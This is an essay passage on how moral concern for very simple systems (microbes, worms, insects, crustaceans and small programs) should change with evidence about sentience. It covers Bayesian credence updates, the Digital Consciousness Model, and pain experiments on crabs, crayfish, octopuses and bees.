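# How moral concern for very simple systems should change with evidence about sentience and with moral progress

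## Simple systems, sentience and the parts of moral concern that can change

Philosophers have begun to ask whether very simple systems, such as bacteria, worms, insects and small computer programs, might have experiences that matter morally. It is doubtful that most of them do. But biologists keep learning more about these systems, and opinions about who deserves moral concern have changed a good deal over the centuries. So anyone who decides today how much to care about a worm also has to decide whether that answer should be open to change and, if so, what should change it.

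Bacteria, nematodes and small reinforcement-learning programs show the range of very simple systems. A bacterium is a single cell with no neurons, though it responds to its surroundings, and bacteria are extraordinarily numerous. A nematode is a roundworm, usually a tiny one. The best-studied species, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, is about a millimetre long and in its common form has 302 neurons. A reinforcement-learning program starts each step in some state, picks an action, moves to a new state and receives a number called a reward. It then adjusts how likely it is to pick that action in that state, so that it collects more reward over many rounds.

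Brian Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, argued that the program belongs on the list because its learning rule is a simplified version of one that the dopamine system in animal brains appears to use. He concluded that even the programs of that time deserved a very small but nonzero amount of concern.

All three are minimal systems, meaning organisms or programs far simpler than a vertebrate. The term refers only to how a system is built, so a minimal system may or may not feel anything. In *The Edge of Sentience*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2024) warns against inferring sentience from intelligence or brain size, since sentience could vary independently of both. The three systems also differ greatly from one another, since the bacterium is alive but has no nervous system, the worm has one, and the program is not alive.

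### What the terms mean

Birch gives the example of a child chasing a ball across a field. There are physical facts about both, but it also feels like something to be the child, and it doesn't feel like anything to be the ball. Consciousness, in the sense that matters here, is having any subjective experience at all. It does not require thought, language or self-awareness.

Sentience is narrower than consciousness. It is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. The difference could matter for a creature like the nematode. Birch mentions a speculation by Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka that the earliest nerve nets produced a kind of contentless feeling, like static on a television screen. An animal with only that feeling would be conscious, but it would not be sentient unless the feeling was pleasant or unpleasant.

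Not everyone uses the words this way. David Chalmers points out in *Sentience and Moral Status* that some writers use "sentience" for consciousness in general, some for good and bad feelings only, and some for mere responsiveness to stimuli. A bacterium is clearly sentient in the last sense, but so is a thermostat, and responsiveness alone doesn't give either one moral status. Many arguments about "sentient" plants and microbes go wrong by confusing these senses.

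A being has moral standing if it matters morally for its own sake. In *Moral Circle Explosion*, Jeff Sebo compares a painting with a person. Destroying the painting may be wrong, but only because of the people who care about it, whereas destroying the person is wrong partly for that person's sake. Similarly, we can have excellent reasons to protect the bacteria in someone's gut without supposing that the bacteria have standing. Sentientism is the view that sentience is necessary and sufficient for standing.

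Moral weight is how much a being's interests count compared with another's, if it has moral standing. Sebo describes a disagreement about moral weight between Peter Singer and Shelly Kagan. Suppose someone can save either an elephant or a mouse. Singer thinks the elephant may come first because it can suffer more, but that equal amounts of suffering count equally whoever has them. Kagan thinks the elephant's suffering also counts for more than the same amount of suffering in the mouse, because the elephant's capacities give it a higher status. Applied to a nematode, the disagreement is about whether a faint pain in the worm, if it can feel pain at all, counts as much as an equally faint pain in a human.

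A being's moral standing does not determine what protection it should get. Birch (2026) argues in *How to Live Nonviolently in a Large Sentient World* that strong rights for individual insects are untenable, although he takes their sentience seriously.

The last term is credence, the probability that a person assigns to a claim. We need it because nobody can inspect a worm's experiences. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong write in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* that researchers do not know what consciousness is, what it does, whether it comes in degrees, which things have it or how to test for it. A plain yes or no about whether a worm is sentient would therefore overstate what anyone knows, and a rough probability may be the best available answer.

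Having a 1% credence that worms are sentient is different from claiming that worms are 1% sentient, which is a claim about how much they feel rather than how likely they are to feel anything. Some writers think that claims about degrees of sentience also make sense. In *Boundaries of Consideration*, Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023) leans towards a view without sharp lines, on which the felt experience that is conspicuous in a few groups of animals exists in fainter but real forms in others. *What is sentience?* draws firmer lines between mere objects such as rocks and machines, living things that feel nothing, and conscious beings. It puts plants and "arguably the simplest of animals" in the second group.

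### Four parts of concern

A system's expected moral weight is the probability that it is sentient multiplied by the weight it would have if it were. Someone who comes to care more about insects may have raised either number, or both. In *Bacteria, Plants, and Graded Sentience*, an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik supposes a 40% probability that insects are sentient. If they are, he gives a 50% chance to weighing an insect at least a tenth as much as a human. Multiplying these (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1) gives each insect an expected weight of 0.02 of a human's, as a lower estimate. With about 10¹⁸ insects alive, the total is roughly 10¹⁶ human equivalents, compared with about 10¹⁰ humans.

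Whether anyone should act on such a product is a hard question, and Tomasik himself came to doubt this style of argument. The example is useful because it separates things that usually occur together.

One part is the probability of sentience, which an experiment on insect behaviour could change without affecting the rest of the calculation. Another is the weight. A reader persuaded by Kagan might cut it from a tenth to a hundredth while still thinking that insects are 40% likely to feel pain.

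The number of systems can also change by enormous factors for reasons unrelated to minds. Tomasik starts from an estimate of 5 × 10³⁰ bacteria on Earth, most of them deep underground or under the seabed. He also reports a survey of South Pacific sediments that found 1,000 to 10,000 times fewer cells than at the same depths in previously explored places. If that pattern held widely, the total at stake with bacteria would be much smaller, even with no new evidence about whether they are sentient. People change the numbers too. Sebo stresses that humans are breeding, engineering and building new kinds of possible subjects, and a program can run in as many copies as someone has computers for.

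It isn't always clear what to count, though. Tomasik asks whether the cells inside an animal's body should count individually if free-living bacteria do. Some people who care about small creatures would rather not base their case on numbers, and one can think that a single insect's pain would matter regardless of how many insects there are. *Caring about bugs isn't weird*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, expresses regret at having made concern for insects sound like a wild gamble that only their vast numbers could justify.

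The fourth part is the moral principles that make the other three relevant. The sum above assumes that suffering is bad wherever it occurs and that amounts of it add up. Someone with different principles can accept every number and still care about different things. For example, a person who thinks being alive is enough for moral standing will give the bacterium some concern even if it has zero probability of being sentient.

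Tomasik himself has criticized this division. In a 2016 note to the essay, he called its talk of a "probability of sentience" confused and said that many disagreements about consciousness are mostly ethical. His reason, set out in the 2014 paper, is that "conscious" may work like "table": people group physical processes under the word, and in borderline cases there is no hidden fact to discover, only a choice about what to care about. If that is right, then for the simplest systems the first part of concern reduces to the fourth. Most researchers who run experiments on animal sentience assume that it does not. Either way, it helps to ask which part of their concern someone has revised.

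### New facts, better arguments and drift

Imagine a cook who has always boiled crayfish alive and thinks they feel nothing. She reads that crayfish show anxiety-like behaviour and that drugs for human anxiety alter it, so she starts to stun them first. She still holds the principle that one should not hurt an animal for no good reason, but she has changed her view of which animals can be hurt.

British law changed in a similar way, on a larger scale. *The legal protection of sentient invertebrates* (2023) credits the crayfish findings and work on hermit crabs with bringing decapod crustaceans (crabs, lobsters and their relatives) and cephalopods (octopuses and squid) under the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. The Animal Sentience Committee's *welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of ‘animals’* traces their inclusion to a review of the evidence by the London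 School of Economics. The change also had a political side, as the government's amendment followed calls from members across the House of Lords, according to UK Parliament's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill completes passage through Parliament* (2022).

New facts can also reduce moral concern. *Should ChatGPT make us downweight our belief in the consciousness of non-human animals?* treats ChatGPT as not conscious and examines whether its human-like behaviour weakens the inference from animals' behaviour to their experience. This question is about evidence, although the answer would affect how people treat animals.

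A better moral argument, by contrast, can rely on facts a person already knows. Suppose a man believes that only beings capable of reasoning have moral standing, and a friend points out that this excludes babies and some adults with severe brain damage. He already knew the relevant facts about babies but had never tested his principle against them. Sebo makes the same objection to the view that moral standing is based on rationality.

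Chalmers imagines "philosophical Vulcans", who consciously perceive, think and pursue goals but never feel anything as good or bad. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour's drive, and infers that moral standing does not require good or bad feelings. His opponents reply that a being without such feelings has no real desires, and so no interests that anyone could harm. He answers that people want plenty of things that give them no pleasure. A reader who accepts this, along with his more tentative view that consciousness alone is enough for moral standing, would have to take the worm whose only experience is static more seriously than before, even without any new evidence about worms.

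The third kind of change is value drift, a change in values that better evidence or better reasoning did not cause. A student joins a laboratory that works on nematodes and feels uneasy whenever she throws out a dish of them. A year later she feels nothing. If she only got used to it, her values have drifted. Drift can also increase concern, as when someone names a robot vacuum cleaner and begins to feel sorry for it. Writers do not agree on the term. The EA Forum's *Value drift* applies it to any change in the values of a person or community, welcome or not, while *Is value drift net positive, net negative, or neither?* also records a much narrower use, for people who become less motivated to act altruistically. The broad use does not distinguish the student from the man who thought about babies.

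The difference matters because the sensible response varies with the cause. The cook should ask whether the crayfish study was sound and whether other laboratories get the same result, and if it holds up she should change what she does and leave her principles alone. More crayfish studies would be no use to the man with the theory about reason. He needs to test the premises, look for the best reply, and then apply the revised principle to cases where he dislikes the result. As for the student, her new indifference gives her no reason to think that worms matter less. She should work out where it came from, and until she finds a reason behind it she has no cause to let it overrule what she thought before. (Her original unease might have had no good basis either, but that needs its own examination.)

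Changes in moral concern often have both ethical and empirical causes. Sebo says that Western philosophers have widened the circle of beings they care about partly for ethical reasons, since more of them now reject the idea that species membership decides who matters, and partly for empirical ones, since fewer believe that consciousness requires a soul or advanced language. People are also good at supplying reasons after the fact, so the student may say she has learned that worms are just bundles of reflexes even if no evidence changed her mind. One way to check is to ask her for a finding that would persuade someone who has never worked in the laboratory.

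### Four answers

There are four main positions on whether moral concern for very simple systems should change. The simplest is that it should stay fixed whatever anyone learns. That could mean never counting these systems, and Tomasik reports that it once seemed obvious to him that bacteria should not count. It could also mean always counting them if they are alive, on the view that being alive is enough for moral standing.

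On another view, moral concern for a system should rise and fall with the probability that it is sentient, and that probability should be updated on evidence by the standard rules. The present level of concern for any system then has no special status, because it is an estimate that changes as evidence comes in.

Birch's framework belongs to a third family, which keeps a principle fixed and lets its application change. The principle is a duty to avoid causing gratuitous suffering to sentient beings, whether on purpose or through recklessness or negligence. He applies it using two categories. A sentience candidate is a system whose sentience is a realistic possibility and whose welfare risks people can identify well enough to design precautions. An investigation priority doesn't meet that standard, but further research could plausibly make it a candidate, and human activity affects it in ways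 that might then call for precautions. Birch classes adult insects as sentience candidates and nematodes as investigation priorities. He wants people to decide on precautions through informed, democratic processes and to revisit those decisions periodically and whenever significant new evidence appears.

The fourth position makes concern easy to extend and hard to withdraw. The 2022 Act works this way. Section 5 lets a minister add more invertebrates to the definition of "animal" by regulation, provided that both Houses of Parliament approve a draft. The section gives no power to remove an animal, so removing crabs would presumably need a new Act. The Animal Sentience Committee writes that the list "may expand" as understanding of sentience develops, and does not mention that it might shrink.

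These positions can agree for a long time, especially while the evidence keeps pointing towards sentience, but they diverge when it points the other way. Suppose that a laboratory traced a nematode's entire response to a harmful chemical to a handful of reflexes, leaving nothing that looked like pain. Someone with a fixed view would care about nematodes as much as before, while someone who follows the evidence would care less, by however much the result lowered the probability of sentience. On Birch's approach, the duty would remain, but nematodes might no longer be an investigation priority. Under a rule that resists withdrawal, nematodes would keep any protection they already had until the case against their sentience was much stronger than the original case for protecting them.

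## How a finding changes the probability that a system is sentient

The laboratory found only reflexes in nematodes. How much this should lower anyone's credence that nematodes are sentient depends on how probable the result was if they are sentient, compared with how probable it was if they are not. If it was equally probable either way, it is no evidence at all, however careful the work. Bayes' rule can be used to calculate the new credence from the old one and these two probabilities.

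### The rule and an example

The rule is simplest in odds. A 5% probability is the same as odds of 1 to 19, one chance for and nineteen against. To take account of a finding, multiply:

odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the finding is if the system is sentient than if it is not. The starting probability is usually called the prior, and the resulting one the posterior.

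Suppose a species of worm has a 5% prior probability of being sentient, and researchers test it for a marker, an observable feature that counts as evidence for or against sentience. Suppose also that 60% of sentient systems and 20% of non-sentient systems have this marker. If researchers find it in the worm, the likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3. The odds of sentience rise from 1:19 to 3:19, a probability of 3/22, or 13.6%. If they search properly and don't find it, the likelihood ratio is 40/80, or 1/2. The odds then fall from 1:19 to 1:38, a probability of about 2.6%.

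Counting species gives the same answer. Suppose there are 1,000 species like this one, and 50 of them are sentient. The marker appears in 30 of the 50 sentient species and 190 of the 950 others. So 30 of the 220 species with the marker are sentient, which is 13.6%. The finding tripled the odds of sentience, but most species with the marker are not sentient, because there were so many more non-sentient species to begin with.

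Finding a marker and failing to find it can change the probability of sentience by very different amounts. Suppose that 10% of sentient systems show some elaborate behaviour, compared with 2% of non-sentient ones. Seeing it would raise the probability that the worm is sentient from 5% to about 21%, but not seeing it would only lower the probability to 4.6%. When a marker is very common, failing to find it can have the larger effect. If 98% of sentient systems and 60% of non-sentient ones react to damage, then a reaction raises the probability from 5% to about 8%, while no reaction lowers it to about 0.3%.

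### Results that have not come in yet

Before anyone runs the first experiment, the chance of finding the marker is 22% and the chance of not finding it is 78%. Weighting each posterior by its chance gives

0.22 × 13.6% + 0.78 × 2.6% = 3% + 2% = 5%

which is where we started. This holds whatever numbers one puts in. The 5% of cases in which the worm is sentient divide into those where it has the marker (3%) and those where it lacks it (2%), and the average just adds them up again.

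So if someone thinks there is a 5% chance that worms are sentient, but expects the next decade of research to raise that to 10% on average, she should be at 10% already. She may think that biologists keep finding more in simple animals than people expected, and that this will continue. If that is a good prediction, she should raise her probability now. The next study may still be more likely to lower her probability than to raise it. In the example, there is a 78% chance of a small fall and a 22% chance of a larger rise.

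The rule applies only to changes in credence that come from responding well to evidence. If a person expects a moving film about worms to raise her credence that they are sentient to 10%, she is predicting how easily she can be swayed, and that prediction gives her no reason to raise her credence in advance.

For the same reason, null results have to count as evidence. Suppose journals publish only positive findings, and readers don't change their credence when nothing is published. They raise their credence to 13.6% for the 220 species with the marker and leave it at 5% for the other 780. Their average credence is then 6.9%, although only 5% of the species are sentient, and every further round of selective publication raises it again. A reader who hears that a study took place but never hears the result should probably suspect a null result and lower her credence a little.

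Suppose one laboratory reports the marker and a second fails to replicate the finding. If the second study convinces everyone that the worm lacks the marker, the credence should fall from 13.6% to 2.6%, not back to 5%. The 5% figure was right when we had no idea whether the worm had the marker, and now we know that it doesn't. If the two studies together make the marker equally likely to be present or absent, the credence should be halfway between 13.6% and 2.6%, at about 8%.

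A negative result is evidence against sentience only if the test could have detected sentience in that kind of system. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI systems, says that a marker nobody can measure in a given kind of system should get a likelihood ratio of one, which leaves the probability of sentience unchanged. For example, a program with no body cannot tend a wound, so its failure to do so is not evidence that it lacks sentience. The paper distinguishes this from cases where researchers can measure the marker but something other than consciousness could explain the result, as when a chatbot behaves in human-like ways because it imitates people.

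### The Digital Consciousness Model

The 60% and 20% in the example are not measurements. For real systems, someone has to supply such numbers, and Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) tried to do this on a large scale in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*. Their model, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, estimates the probability that a system is conscious rather than sentient.

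The model's bottom layer consists of 206 indicators, which are markers in the sense used here, such as whether the system consists mainly of carbon compounds, whether it represents itself differently from other things, and how well it solves a set of visual puzzles. The indicators are evidence for 20 broader features, such as biological similarity, self-modelling and intelligence, mostly by way of 70 subfeatures. The features in turn are evidence for consciousness, but the strength of that evidence depends on the stance, meaning a theory of consciousness or a looser outlook on it. The model has 13 stances. One is global workspace theory, which links consciousness to a central store that broadcasts selected information to many specialised processes. On another, a system is more likely to be conscious if dealing with it feels like dealing with a person.

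The researchers graded the strength of each link in words and then converted the grades into numbers. They gave one grade for support, which is the likelihood ratio when the feature is present, and another for what they call demandingness, which is how rarely non-conscious systems have the feature. If a feature has the top grade for both, its presence multiplies the odds by 45 and its absence multiplies them by 0.1. If both grades are weak, the multipliers are 1.2 and 0.88, so the feature hardly changes the odds.

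Experts first estimate the probability that the system has each indicator. A computer then randomly marks each indicator as present or absent according to those probabilities, so that an indicator rated at 80% is present in about 80% of the draws. For each draw, the computer calculates a posterior under every stance, starting from the same prior of one in six. After hundreds of draws, the researchers average the results across stances, giving more weight to the stances that 13 consciousness experts had rated as more plausible.

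The model was run on humans, chickens, language models from 2024, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that played a psychotherapist by matching keywords to fixed scripts.

| System | Median probability of consciousness, from a prior of 1/6 | Range of medians across stances | Likelihood ratio of all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | 0.6% | up to 3% | 0.05 |
| 2024 language models | 8% | 2% to 57% | 0.43 |
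| Chickens | 49% | 20% to 82% | 4.6 |
| Humans | 85% | 60% to 96% | 28.3 |

(The ratio for ELIZA seems to come from rounding its posterior up to 1%. The 0.6% in the table implies a ratio nearer 0.03.)

On these figures, the evidence cuts the odds that the 2024 language models are conscious by a little more than half, and the odds that ELIZA is conscious by a factor of at least 20. Under four of the 13 stances, the evidence raised the probability that the language models are conscious. It raised the probability for chickens under all 13, although under some it barely did.

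Shiller and colleagues tentatively endorse the direction of each update and the ranking of the four systems, but not the percentages. They write that it would be a mistake to conclude that language models have an 8% chance of being conscious or chickens a 50% chance, because both figures depend so heavily on the prior. In the discussion under *Digital consciousness model results and key takeaways*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, a member of the team adds that nobody should plug the results directly into back-of-the-envelope calculations. That rules out, for example, multiplying the chicken figure by the number of chickens.

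The data also come from few experts. Sixteen answered questions about language models, ten of them only in part, and two answered questions about chickens. The researchers filled in the answers for humans and ELIZA themselves. In August 2026, The Economist used the same model and indicators with updated data and a calibration step from a version that the team has yet to publish, so the figures in the table are not the latest. The initial version did not cover insects or nematodes, though the team hopes to add them.

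### Why people with the same data end up far apart

The most obvious reason people reach different probabilities from the same finding is that they start with different priors. With the worm finding's likelihood ratio of 3, a person who starts at 0.1% moves to 0.3%, one who starts at 5% moves to 13.6%, and one who starts at 50% moves to 75%. None of them has made a mistake, and they agree completely about the experiment. For a bacterium or a small program, the likelihood ratios may be close to one, which would leave the posterior close to the prior.

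Shiller and colleagues chose a prior of one in six partly because it makes the differences between systems easy to see, and they don't claim that it is neutral. With a prior of 50%, the human figure rises from 85% to 95%. In the forum discussion, the team member says that they chose the prior early, but would probably have reconsidered it if it had given really implausible results across the board for humans, chickens and ELIZA. That seems reasonable, but it means that sensible results for those three support the model less than they appear to. The same check can't be done for a nematode, because nobody knows which results would be implausible.

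Whether evidence raises or lowers the average probability across stances can depend on the prior, because averaging the stances is not itself a Bayesian step. Suppose two stances have equal weight, and the evidence multiplies the odds of sentience by 10 on one and divides them by 10 on the other. With a prior of one in six, the average rises to 34%. With a prior of one half it doesn't change, and with a prior of five in six it falls to 66%. Shiller and colleagues tried several priors and report that the direction of the update stayed the same for their four systems, except under one stance on language models. But the more the stances disagree about a system, the less safe it is to assume that the direction will stay the same.

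Markers also overlap, so treating each as separate evidence can overstate the probability of sentience. Two independent markers, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would take the worm from 5% to 32%. Ten would take it to 99.97%. But if the second marker is another effect of the mechanism behind the first, the credence should stay at 13.6%, where the first marker put it. Shiller and colleagues borrow Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys another copy of the same paper to check it. A long list of a worm's responses to harm could be similarly redundant if one simple circuit produces all of them.

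Their model treats indicators as independent once we know whether the system has the feature above them, an assumption they call unrealistic. Grouping the indicators helps somewhat. If there are 20 tests of a system's grammar and two of its grasp of meaning, all 20 feed into a single subfeature, so they can't outweigh the other two just because there are more of them. Grouping doesn't help when whole features are correlated, and the results will then tend to be too extreme.

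People also disagree about the likelihood ratio, because it depends on what one thinks consciousness is. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), longtime defenders of global workspace theory, discuss a language model that on their account approximates the functional architecture of conscious processing. They still urge caution, partly because the model has no body and no lasting memory of events. A theorist who thinks only the architecture matters would give the finding a high ratio, while one who thinks consciousness depends on a living body could accept the finding and still give it a ratio near one.

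Simple animals produce the same disagreement in reverse. *From cacophony to hierarchy* sorts theories by the level at which they locate consciousness, such as outward behaviour, computation, or the way a living body maintains itself. It gives the example of an imaginary fly that has all six markers of bodily self-maintenance but only four of the seven computational ones. For someone with a computational theory, the weight of the bodily markers depends on how tightly the two levels are linked. If the right bodily organisation guarantees the right computations, the model raises the probability that the fly has those computations to nearly 100%, despite the mixed computational evidence. If the link is set at 80%, the bodily evidence has less effect. The paper favours the looser link because the strict one fails for people with complete locked-in syndrome, who are conscious and have the right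 brain organisation but cannot move at all.

The averages in the Digital Consciousness Model hide a similar split. Its 13 experts gave the biological analogy stance, on which similarity to living organisms is the main evidence, a mean plausibility of 5.5 out of 10, but two gave it a zero and three gave it a nine. A commenter on the forum summary compares this to averaging seven-year-olds' guesses about how gravity weakens with distance. If 60% pick the right exponent, −2, and the rest divide equally between −20 and −200, the average is a useless −45.2. He thinks that when models disagree this much, the priority should be more research rather than a consensus figure. The team replies that experts disagree fundamentally, and that a shared estimate still has value even if everyone considers it flawed. Both points seem right, since a compromise can help a committee reach a decision without being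 anyone's best estimate of the truth.

Finally, nobody can check the resulting probabilities for nonhuman systems. A doctor can find out how often a blood test is right by trying it on patients whose diagnosis is already certain, but the only certain cases of consciousness are human. A likelihood ratio that holds for humans may not hold for a worm, and no worm has been confirmed as sentient or insentient to test it on. Errors in the ratios can also be large. When Shiller and colleagues replaced their fine grades of evidence with a coarser set, the probability that humans are conscious under global workspace theory dropped from about 80% to about 40%. We know the second figure is too low only because we already know that humans are conscious.

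### Splitting the question

McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, concludes that estimates of this kind will keep a wide margin of error. Researchers disagree about what counts as a marker of consciousness, how much weight each marker deserves and whether any apply to AI. He doubts that better measurement will help, because he thinks consciousness is unusually resistant to scientific explanation. This is a serious problem for anyone who needs an exact percentage, but less so for anyone comparing systems. Few people would insist, for example, that the sentience of chickens and the sentience of ELIZA are equally uncertain.

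The probability that a system is sentient is the probability that it is conscious, multiplied by the probability that, if it is conscious, it has valenced states, meaning states that are good or bad for it. McClelland suggests studying the second factor, which researchers can do without settling the first. He gives the example of sharks, which lack the cone cells they would need to tell colours apart. We can therefore rule out that they experience colour without knowing whether they are conscious.

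McClelland argues that researchers can look for valence without looking for consciousness, even if an unfelt feeling is a contradiction, because they only need to look for states that would feel good or bad if they were conscious. He admits that this research will also be uncertain, but expects ordinary scientific work to reduce the uncertainty.

Suppose a worm has a 10% chance of being conscious, and a 30% chance of having valenced states if it is. Its probability of sentience is then 3%. If biologists showed that it has no valenced states, its probability of sentience would fall to zero. If they showed that it does have them, without changing the probability that it is conscious, its probability of sentience would rise only to 10%.

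## What has been found in crustaceans, insects, worms, plants and single cells

Most experiments on simple animals look for one valenced state, pain. But an animal can react to damage without feeling anything. A person who touches a hot stove starts to pull their hand back before they feel pain, and a crab that pulls back its leg may be showing only a similar reflex. So experimenters look for behaviour that a reflex would not explain, such as an animal putting up with a shock because it would lose something by escaping.

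### The eight criteria

*Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch, Burn and colleagues, 2021) was written for the UK government, which was deciding whether a new animal welfare law should cover octopuses, crabs and their relatives. It sets out eight criteria for sentience, of which the first four concern the nervous system and the other four concern behaviour.

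1. The animal has nociceptors, which are receptors for harmful stimuli.
2. It has brain regions that combine information from different senses.
3. Nerves connect the nociceptors to those regions.
4. Its own neurotransmitters, or drugs such as painkillers and anti-anxiety medicines, change how it responds to harm.
5. It makes trade-offs, weighing a harmful stimulus against a possible reward.
6. It protects itself flexibly, for example by tending the particular part of the body that is hurt.
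7. It learns to associate harmful stimuli with neutral ones, or learns new ways to avoid harm.
8. When injured, it values painkillers or anaesthetics, for example by going to places where it can get them.

The team reviewed more than 300 studies and rated its confidence that each group of animals meets each criterion. High or very high confidence on seven criteria counts as very strong evidence of sentience, on five as strong evidence, and on three as substantial evidence. Low confidence means that the evidence is thin or poor, so an unstudied animal's low score doesn't show that it fails the criteria.

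Octopuses did best, with seven. Birch describes an experiment by Robyn Crook, who injected acetic acid into the arms of pygmy octopuses. The octopuses scraped at the skin there and afterwards avoided the chamber where this had happened, even if they had preferred it before. They came to prefer a chamber where Crook had given them a local anaesthetic, which also stopped the scraping and the extra activity in the nerves between arm and brain. Each group had only seven or eight animals, but the results are consistent with one another. The octopuses changed which chamber they preferred. If they had merely linked the patterned walls with the acid, the sight of the walls should have made them scrape instead.

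No single criterion proves that an animal is sentient. Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025), in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, defend the list of eight criteria but point out that unconscious humans still meet the first four. Rats without a working forebrain protect themselves flexibly, and cats in the same condition can learn simple associations. So most of the criteria can each be met by a human or animal that probably feels nothing, although none of these cases meets them all. Fischer and colleagues reply that the list is meant for deciding when to take precautions, which requires less evidence than showing that an animal is sentient.

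Some of the criteria may also overlap. In her foreword to the 2021 review, the psychologist Nicola Clayton wonders whether the fourth and eighth tend to occur together, since both involve painkillers.

### Crustaceans

Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and rarely leave one unless they have another to move into. Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel tested how much a crab would put up with to keep a good shell. They ran wires into the shells and gave the crabs repeated shocks, raising the voltage each time. Some crabs had periwinkle shells, which the species prefers, and others had top shells, which it likes less. On average, crabs left the preferred shells at 17.7 volts and the others at 15.0 (Elwood 2025, *Changing priorities about protective shelters*). Elwood argues that a reflex would not depend on the quality of the shell.

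*A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* reports that the type of shell made no difference to the voltage at which the crabs first flinched. So the flinch may well have been a reflex, but leaving the shell seems to have been more than a reflex.

In a second experiment, Elwood and Appel used weaker shocks of a fixed strength. Eight of the 22 crabs in less preferred shells left them, compared with four of the 33 in preferred shells. Some of those that left then attacked the shell, as they would in a fight over it. When offered a new shell, the crabs that had stayed approached it sooner than unshocked crabs did, inspected it less and were more likely to move in. A later study found similar changes a day after the shocks, far longer than a reflex lasts.

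The statistics in these famous experiments are weak. Birch and colleagues note that the voltage result had a p-value of 0.0465, just below the usual cut-off of 0.05, using a test that looked for a difference in only one direction. The more common two-directional test would have given 0.093, which is not usually considered significant. The second experiment's p-value was also just below the cut-off, at 0.047. The two kinds of shell also have different shapes, so the wires may have pressed closer to the crab in the top shells and given it a stronger shock. Elwood himself raised this possibility in a 2016 paper with Barry Magee.

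Magee and Elwood then tested a different trade-off by putting the smell of a predator in the water. The crabs that left their shells did so at the same average voltage as before, but far fewer left: 41% with the predator smell, 80% with another smell and 95% with none. The crabs seem to have weighed the shock against the danger outside. But a strong smell of mussels, which crabs eat, also kept them in their shells, so perhaps any strong smell has this effect. Birch and colleagues had only medium confidence that hermit crabs make trade-offs of the relevant kind.

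Later work on shore crabs avoids the problem with shells. Shore crabs hide from light. In *Trade-Offs between Avoidance of Noxious Electric Shock and Avoidance of Bright Light*, Barr and Elwood (2024) put them in a lit tank with a dark shelter and shocked some of them when they went in. After 12-volt shocks, fewer crabs went back to the shelter in later trials, but more did so when the light was bright than when it was dim. They were not being shocked when they decided, so they were using a memory of the shock. Elwood accepts that the decision to leave the shelter showed no sign of a trade-off, but only six of the crabs given the stronger shock ever left, which is too few to tell whether there was one.

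Crabs have also failed some tests. Magee and Elwood let shore crabs visit two shelters in turn, one of which always gave them shocks, and then let them choose between the two with the current off. Thirty-six of 66 crabs chose the safe shelter and 30 chose the other, which is about what chance would produce. This is only weak evidence against a capacity for learning, because the task was hard and shore crabs had done better in an earlier experiment where they could reach both shelters at once.

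The best crustacean evidence may come from studies of anxiety in crayfish. Crayfish that had received electric shocks avoided the bright arms of a maze and had more serotonin in their brains. Injecting serotonin into calm crayfish made them avoid the bright arms too, and a human anti-anxiety drug made the stressed ones explore again. The first study used 267 crayfish, and its main result has held up in follow-ups. Birch and colleagues still counted this work towards the fourth criterion only, because stress might simply make a crayfish more sensitive to light, which would not require it to weigh one thing against another.

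Researchers found strong evidence of sentience in true crabs, which met five of their criteria. They found substantial evidence in lobsters, crayfish, and hermit crabs and their relatives, with each group meeting three. The group that includes most farmed shrimp met one. In one experiment, prawns groomed an antenna that had acid on it, but other researchers saw no grooming when they tried this with three other species, including crayfish.

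The anatomy of the farmed shrimp weakens the case that they are sentient. Crustaceans have a brain region linked to learning and memory, and in the whiteleg shrimp it is shrunken and poorly differentiated. Birch takes seriously the possibility that some crustacean lineages evolved sentience and then lost it, although he thinks this would be very hard to establish. He counts crabs, lobsters and crayfish as sentience candidates and this group of shrimp as an investigation priority. The 2021 review nevertheless recommended that the law cover all of them, mainly because dividing the decapods by suborder would confuse people.

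Experts have clearly become more willing to regard crustaceans as possibly sentient. In 1991 a British working party named only cephalopods as likely candidates for sentience among the invertebrates. In 2005 a European panel recommended protecting decapods in research, but the directive that followed left them out after people in the bioscience sector complained about extra bureaucracy. By 2021 the UK government was ready to accept the recommendation. Several lines of research together seem to justify the change in opinion, though the best-known experiment alone would not support much of it.

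### Insects

Older evidence suggested that insects do not feel pain. In 1927 the entomologist Harold Bastin published a photograph of a dragonfly eating its own detached abdomen. In 1984 C. H. Eisemann and colleagues described a locust that kept feeding while a mantis ate it, and wrote that they knew of no insect that limped or guarded an injury. These observations should lower our credence that insects feel pain, since most animals that feel pain would presumably react to being eaten.

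How far it should fall depends on what else could explain the behaviour. Birch suggests that local nerve centres may handle injuries to an insect's body while the brain evaluates other things. Even the sceptics did not rule out pain in insects. V. B. Wigglesworth, who had pinched caterpillars with forceps and seen no lasting reaction, was sure that heat could hurt insects, and Eisemann's group advised researchers to anaesthetise them where possible.

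Later findings fit Wigglesworth's guess about heat. Researchers have traced nerve pathways for intense heat in fly larvae and cockroaches, which shows that insects detect harmful heat but not that it feels bad. In 2022, Matilda Gibbons and colleagues went further by offering bumblebees colour-coded feeders with sugar solutions of different strengths, some on pads heated to 55 °C. The bees avoided the hot feeders when the cool ones were sweet, but used the hot ones more as the sugar in the cool ones got weaker.

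An important advantage of this design over the hermit crab one is that the bees could choose by colour before they felt any heat, so they must have been comparing what they expected to find. The result still doesn't show that the heat felt bad, because an animal could store one number for expected sugar and another for expected heat, and subtract, without any experience. But as with the crabs, a trade-off of this kind should raise our credence in sentience somewhat.

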